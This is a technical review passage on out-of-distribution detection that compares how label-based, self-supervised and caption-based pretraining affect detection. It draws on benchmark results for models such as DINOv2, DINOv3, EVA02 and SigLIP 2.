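In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K labels and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100 labels. With CIFAR-10 as the outliers, AUROC rose from a previous best of about 85% to more than 96%. This task is harder than the reverse, in which CIFAR-100 supplies the outliers, and *SSD* had reached only 69.6% on it without labels.

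Fine-tuning seems to account for much of the improvement. In the similar experiment by Ren and colleagues, it raised the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance from 67.2% to 94.4%.

Labels entered these experiments in three places: the pretraining, the fine-tuning, and the outlier score, which needs a centre for each class.

### Frozen features and no labels

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) ran pictures of the known classes through a frozen DINOv3 and gave the detector only the resulting features. Someone still had to collect those pictures, but the detector was not given their class labels.

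They used two scores. One is Mahalanobis distance from a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, much as in *SSD*. The other, called ReSCOPED, uses a small *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise, which takes about two minutes to train on the frozen features. This model provides an estimate of $s(z)$, the gradient of the log probability density at features $z$. The detector then computes

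$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z) \rVert^2}{-\text{Tr}\,(\nabla_z s(z))}$$

The numerator measures how steeply the log density rises at $z$, and the denominator measures how sharply it curves. For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, $s(z) = -z$ and the denominator is $d$, so $T(z) = \lVert z \rVert^2 / d$. With 1,000 dimensions, nearly every draw has a squared length close to 1,000, and so a $T$ close to 1. The density is highest at the centre, but $T$ is 0 there and almost no draw lands nearby. A point twice as far from the centre as a typical draw has a $T$ of about 4. ReSCOPED flags values of $T$ that are rare among the training features, so it would flag both the centre and the distant point, whereas a detector that flagged only low-density points would accept the centre.

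With the large DINOv3, ReSCOPED detected CIFAR-10 outliers with an AUROC of 94.3% when CIFAR-100 was the known data. Ren and colleagues got almost the same result, 94.4%, after fine-tuning on labels, and Fort and colleagues' result was about 2 points higher than ReSCOPED's. Detecting near-outliers this well evidently no longer requires labels on this pair of datasets. But the label-trained networks in this comparison are five years older, so the result doesn't show that labels are a worse way to pretrain.

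Results on other near outliers depend heavily on the size of the model. These are AUROC figures in percent, with CIFAR-10 as the known data for CIFAR-100 outliers and ImageNet-200 as the known data for the other two sets:

| DINOv3 model | CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100, ReSCOPED | SSB-hard, Mahalanobis | SSB-hard, ReSCOPED | NINCO, Mahalanobis | NINCO, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
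| Small | 86.4 | 86.4 | 71.4 | 61.7 | 70.0 | 61.2 |
| Base | 92.3 | 91.9 | 79.5 | 82.9 | 80.0 | 83.8 |
| Large | 97.0 | 96.9 | 86.5 | 85.5 | 90.8 | 91.0 |

Genç and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on the labels of the 200 known classes in ImageNet-200, and its softmax score had an average AUROC of 83.5% on the same two outlier sets. The large DINOv3 does about 5 points better, averaging 88.7% with Mahalanobis distance, but the base model averages 79.7% and the small one only 70.7%. The small model does worse than the ResNet-18 even though it has more parameters and its self-supervised training used over a billion images.

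Barkley and colleagues also compared base-size transformers. One had trained on ImageNet labels, and the others were the three generations of DINO. CIFAR-10 was the known data:

| Base-size network | CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100, ReSCOPED | House numbers, Mahalanobis | House numbers, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 86.9 | 75.9 | 94.2 | 88.5 |
| DINOv1 | 89.5 | 81.9 | 76.1 | 68.3 |
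| DINOv2 | 95.2 | 89.4 | 82.9 | 69.8 |
| DINOv3 | 92.3 | 91.9 | 99.0 | 96.8 |

All three self-supervised networks detect near outliers better than the supervised network does. DINOv1 was pretrained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet-1K and the supervised network on the 14 million of ImageNet-21K, so a larger dataset can't explain DINOv1's lead. On house numbers, which are far outliers, the supervised network beats DINOv1 and DINOv2 by a wide margin.

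The scores may favour the DINO models, though, because a single Gaussian ignores the class structure that supervised training creates. Ren and colleagues found that plain Mahalanobis distance did particularly badly on frozen supervised features. The table has no class-based score for the supervised network.

### Out-of-scope requests in text

Barkley and colleagues ran a similar test on language models with CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant. The known requests belong to 150 intents, such as checking a bank balance, and the outliers are requests for something the assistant does not handle. The researchers averaged the features of all the words in a request and applied the single-Gaussian Mahalanobis distance.

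Frozen Qwen3-4B, a language model from 2025, had an AUROC of 90.3%. Frozen BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, had 79.1%, and the best fine-tuned BERT had 82.1%. Even the smallest Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached 85.6%. The models differ in size and generation as well as in tuning, so these results don't show that fine-tuning is unnecessary.

This comparison also doesn't test the effect of training on labels, because the fine-tuned versions of BERT never trained on the intent labels. They continued to predict hidden words in the known requests, learned to distinguish those requests from a separate collection of text, or did both. Qwen3-4B is a chat model that was trained further on instructions after its self-supervised pretraining.

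The order reversed on a second benchmark, where the known texts are film reviews and the outliers come from other collections. Fine-tuned BERT reached 98.1%, frozen BERT 96.5% and Qwen3-4B 95.1%.

### Fine-tuning a self-supervised model on labels

Training a pretrained model on labels might damage features that are already good. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution data. They began with six frozen, base-size pretrained models. Three were self-supervised (DINOv1, DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder), and three were trained on images paired with captions.

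DINOv2 performed best. With nearest-neighbour distance, it had an average FPR95 of 29.3% over four outlier sets, compared with 54.2% for SigLIP, one of the caption-trained models. A network trained only on ImageNet-1K labels had an average of 38.0%, also with nearest-neighbour distance.

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned all of DINOv2 on ImageNet labels. The figures are FPR95 in percent, with nearest-neighbour distance:

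| Outlier set | Frozen | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 3.0 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Places | 42.8 | 43.3 | 24.3 |
| SUN (scenes) | 36.0 | 36.4 | 17.4 |
| Textures | 35.3 | 28.0 | 18.6 |
| Average | 29.3 | 28.3 | 17.0 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasize that ordinary fine-tuning made detection worse on three of the four sets. But each loss was less than 3 points, and a 7-point gain on textures left the average slightly better. With the softmax score, fine-tuning made detection worse on average, raising FPR95 from 40.9% to 48.1%.

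The last column comes from the paper's own method, which also trains on the labels. It sorts ImageNet's classes into groups of similar ones and gives each group an "expert", a separate copy of the network's last block. Each expert learns to recognize the classes in its group, plus one extra class for pictures from all the other groups. A second component blends training pictures together, with stronger blending for classes that are harder for the network. This version beats the frozen model on all four sets, so the problem was how the network learned from the labels, not the labels themselves.

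These four sets consist mostly of far outliers. Results may differ for near outliers, since Yang, Kar and colleagues found that fine-tuning DINOv2 on labels improved detection of held-out classes.

Zhao and colleagues also tested near outliers, but only on models without this fine-tuning. One test used a thousand randomly chosen classes from OpenImages, a large web collection, as the known data and closely related classes as outliers. With nearest-neighbour distance, DINOv2 had an FPR95 of 17.2%, compared with 33.2% for the network trained on ImageNet-1K labels. DINOv2 had trained on more than a hundred times as many images, so the 16-point difference could come from the amount of data, the lack of labels, or both.

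### How the score changes the ranking

When Janiak and colleagues compared two base-size transformers on outliers from NINCO, the better kind of pretraining depended on the detection score. With plain Mahalanobis distance, DINOv2 had the lower FPR95, at 42.4% compared with 64.1% for a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K labels. With relative Mahalanobis distance, the label-trained network had the lower FPR95, at 45.1% compared with 57.7% for DINOv2. Someone who tested only one of these scores would have reported a decisive win for one kind of pretraining.

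The label-trained transformer also exists in a version fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, for which more scores are available. All figures are FPR95 on NINCO, in percent:

| Score | DINOv2 | Transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K labels |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 48.3 | 61.1 |
| Highest logit | 37.2 | 49.3 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.4 | 40.5 |
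| Mahalanobis++ | 44.5 | 48.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 57.7 | 42.5 |
| ViM | 35.2 | 46.6 |

ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features lie from the main directions of the training data. When each network uses its best-performing score, DINOv2 leads by about 5 points, 35.2% to 40.5%.

In the table, Mahalanobis++, which scales feature vectors to length one, makes both networks worse, one slightly and the other considerably, and reverses their ranking. This is contrary to Müller and Hein's finding that the method consistently improves detection. Averaged over all 21 of Janiak and colleagues' models, however, the scaling helps on NINCO, lowering the FPR95 from 46.5% to 45.0%.

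Even the method used to train the last layer can affect out-of-distribution detection. In *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate*, Marković, Heins and colleagues (2026) kept a large DINOv3 frozen and trained only a classifier on its features, using a Bayesian method that keeps a distribution over the classifier's weights. On three pairs of known data and outliers, this method's FPR95 was lower than that of the better of two other training methods by a factor of 1.4 to 3.2. All three methods used the same features, so a difference of this size between two pretrained models need not come from their pretraining.

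Barkley and colleagues argue that the choice of detector matters less as models grow. In their ImageNet-200 tests, the average gap between Mahalanobis distance and ReSCOPED shrank from 9.3 points for the small DINOv3 to 0.5 points for the large one. But this comparison covers only two scores, and on harder outliers, the results for an even larger DINOv3 vary widely between scores.

### The hardest ImageNet outliers

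Those outliers are in Fi-ImageNet-1k, the 655 pictures from ImageNet's own validation set that show none of its classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested classifiers with several kinds of pretraining on this set and on others. The figures below are percentages, and each is the best result from 21 detectors:

| Network | Pretraining | Parameters | Fi-ImageNet-1k, FPR95 | Fi-ImageNet-1k, AUROC | NINCO, FPR95 | SSB-hard, FPR95 | ImageNet-OOD, FPR95 |
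|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K labels | 87 million | 69.0 | 81.4 | 24.2 | 49.9 | 33.5 |
| DINOv2-g | self-supervised | 1.1 billion | 68.7 | 77.5 | 29.3 | 48.5 | 40.7 |
| DINOv3-7B | self-supervised | 6.7 billion | 64.4 | 81.0 | 18.1 | 51.4 | 38.4 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | self-supervised, then ImageNet-21K labels | 198 million | 67.8 | 83.1 | 17.0 | 41.8 | 25.7 |
| EVA02-L | self-supervised, then ImageNet-21K labels | 305 million | 65.0 | 84.2 | 16.9 | 33.1 | 18.8 |

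All five classifiers were also trained on ImageNet-1K labels. For the two DINO models, only a linear probe was trained on these labels, while for the other three the whole network was fine-tuned.

DINOv3-7B has the lowest FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k, but it beats EVA02-L by only about four images out of 655, which is well within sampling error. EVA02-L has an AUROC 3 points higher than DINOv3-7B, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The ViT-B, which is even smaller and was trained only with labels, matches DINOv3-7B on AUROC.

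DINOv3-7B's narrow win also depends on which detection score is used. Its FPR95 is 64.4% with relative Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to unit length, 70.2% without the scaling, and 93.0% with plain Mahalanobis distance. For EVA02-L, all the Mahalanobis variants fall between 65.0% and 66.7%. EVA02-L has the lower FPR95 with 18 of the 21 detectors, and DINOv3-7B leads by less than one percentage point with the other three.

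All of these figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from picking the best of 21 detectors for each network based on performance on the test outliers. Someone deploying a detector would have to choose without knowing the outliers. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* suggests this may be possible. It predicts a shortlist of good detectors from how tightly a classifier's features cluster by class, though it tests the prediction on much smaller networks.

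Self-supervised pretraining followed by training on many labels gives the most consistent results in the table. This agrees with the smaller CIFAR experiments, where combining labels with a self-supervised task usually worked better than either alone.

### Models that learn from captions

Vision-language models such as SigLIP 2 are neither clearly supervised nor clearly self-supervised. They learn to match images with text from the web, so nobody assigns each image to a class, but the text contains many class names.

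When SigLIP 2 could compare pictures only with the names of the known classes, it had an FPR95 of 71.8% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, worse than all the classifiers in the table. Rozumnyi and colleagues then added names of things that are *not* known classes. If $\cos(x,t)$ is the similarity between picture $x$ and name $t$, the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{known}} e^{\cos(x,t)/0.01}}{\sum_{t \in \text{known}} e^{\cos(x,t)/0.01} + \sum_{t \in \text{extra}} e^{\cos(x,t)/0.01}}$$

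A low value means that the extra names fit better, which marks the picture as an outlier.

Suppose the picture shows a tayra, a South American relative of the weasel, and has a similarity of 0.30 with "weasel", the closest known class. If the closest extra name is "marten", with a similarity of 0.29, the known names get 73% of the total and the detector may well accept the picture. If "tayra" is also on the extra list, with a similarity of 0.33, the share of the known names drops to 5%. (These similarities are invented.)

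The result therefore depends on which extra names the detector has:

| Extra names for SigLIP 2 | FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|
| None | 71.8 |
| 5,000 WordNet terms unlike any known class | 68.9 |
| About 19,600 names of similar things, written by GPT-5.4 | 51.3 |
| Both lists | 51.2 |
| The true names of the outliers | 6.0 |

GPT-5.4 named twenty things that a classifier might mistake for each known class. With these names, the model misses 51.3% of outliers, compared with 64.4% for the best classifier. When given the outliers' true names, it misses one in seventeen. Without extra names, it does badly because it can compare the picture only with the names of known classes, none of which fits an outlier.

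This is an advantage of having a vocabulary, and it doesn't show that captions produce better features than labels or self-supervision. The generated names are a form of outlier exposure in words, and they work much better for some outliers than for others. Averaged over eight vision-language models, the FPR95 on pictures of unfamiliar plants was 1.2% with the WordNet terms and 40.4% with the names from GPT-5.4. As Li and colleagues argued in their 2025 critique, a detector has to rely on some assumption about what outliers look like, which here comes from the list of names.

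### Were the outliers in the pretraining data?

When a model is pretrained on millions of web images, those images probably include most of the things these tests use as outliers, which are supposed to be unfamiliar to the model. Its classifier may have only a thousand classes while its features reflect many more.

The pretraining datasets for DINOv2 and DINOv3 both include outlier classes. DINOv2 was trained on existing collections, including all of ImageNet-21K, and on web images that resembled them (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023). DINOv3 was trained mainly on images from public Instagram posts, which the researchers grouped by appearance and sampled evenly to cover as many visual concepts as possible, along with ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025). The outliers in SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so both models have probably trained on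 many of those exact images.

Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K labels trained on the outlier pictures and also learned to tell the outlier classes from the known ones. A network that had to separate fur seals from sea lions during pretraining, for example, needed features that distinguish them, and those features may survive when it later trains on a set of classes that includes sea lions but not fur seals.

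Results on Fi-ImageNet-1k's companion sets fit this explanation. EVA02-L beats DINOv3-7B by 18 points on SSB-hard and by 20 on ImageNet-OOD, two sets drawn from ImageNet-21K. It leads by only 1 point on NINCO, which has hardly any ImageNet-21K images. The label-pretrained ViT-B is slightly ahead of DINOv3-7B on SSB-hard and 5 points ahead on ImageNet-OOD, but 6 points behind on NINCO. Two other base-size networks trained with ImageNet-21K labels, a Swin V2 and a ConvNeXt, show the same reversal.

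Differences in style may also partly explain why DINOv3-7B does well on NINCO. Most NINCO images come from outside ImageNet, and frozen self-supervised features are very good for detecting such differences.

To settle whether labelled exposure to the outlier classes helps, researchers could remove those classes from the pretraining data, train the same model again, and measure how much worse it detects them. A simpler test, which needs no retraining, is to sort the 522 concepts in Fi-ImageNet-1k by whether they appear among the ImageNet-21K classes. If labelled exposure helps, networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K labels should have their largest advantage on the concepts that appear there.

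Exposure to outlier classes during pretraining can be a legitimate advantage. A company that deploys DINOv3 benefits from what the model has seen, and many of the unfamiliar things its users photograph will be common on the web. But a benchmark of common objects is then weak evidence of how well the model detects outliers that are absent from the pretraining data too, such as a newly designed product or a rare defect. Exposure also makes the term "near outlier" ambiguous, because a class can be missing from the classifier's training classes but present in the pretraining data. Nor does exposure guarantee good detection, since the largest DINOv2 that Li and colleagues tested still had an error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, even when a linear classifier could train on labelled outliers.

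### Isolating the effect of labels

The cleanest comparison would train two networks of the same design on the same images, at the same resolution and with about the same amount of computation, one with class labels and one without. The training images would not include the outlier classes. Researchers would then either freeze both networks or fine-tune both on the same known classes, and would choose each network's outlier score using only in-distribution data.

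Du and colleagues did something close to this with small networks on CIFAR, where labels improved near-outlier detection by 9 to 16 points. At the scale of ImageNet-21K, the nearest equivalent is a pair of base-size EVA02 models in Janiak and colleagues' results. One learned from ImageNet-21K pictures by filling in hidden patches, and the other went on to train on the labels of the same pictures. These are their FPR95 figures on NINCO, in percent:

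| Score | Before label training | After label training |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 54.7 | 47.1 |
| Highest logit | 50.5 | 45.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 63.2 | 56.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.1 | 63.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 51.5 | 39.3 |

Detection improved whichever score was used, although the second model was slightly less accurate on ImageNet-1K. Both models used the same pictures, so more varied data can't explain the gain. But the second model also trained for longer and used them at twice the width and height, which could help with fine details. EVA02 is also not purely self-supervised, because its targets for the hidden patches come from a model trained on captions.

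The gain was less consistent for other kinds of outliers. On average across NINCO and four other sets, relative Mahalanobis distance improved from 44.0% to 36.7%, but plain Mahalanobis distance worsened from 53.4% to 56.5%.

Rozumnyi and colleagues report results for two more pairs of base-size transformers, all pretrained on captions. In each pair, one network was then trained directly on ImageNet-1K labels, while the other was first trained on the labels of about 12,000 ImageNet classes. The extra stage lowered the FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k from 77.1% in both pairs to 73.9% in one and 73.4% in the other, and raised accuracy on the known classes by less than a point. However, the extra stage added images as well as labels, and some of the 12,000 classes may be among the outliers.

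In all three pairs, the training on labels followed pretraining without class labels. These comparisons are therefore evidence that a large set of labels adds something to such pretraining, but they don't show which of the two would do better alone.
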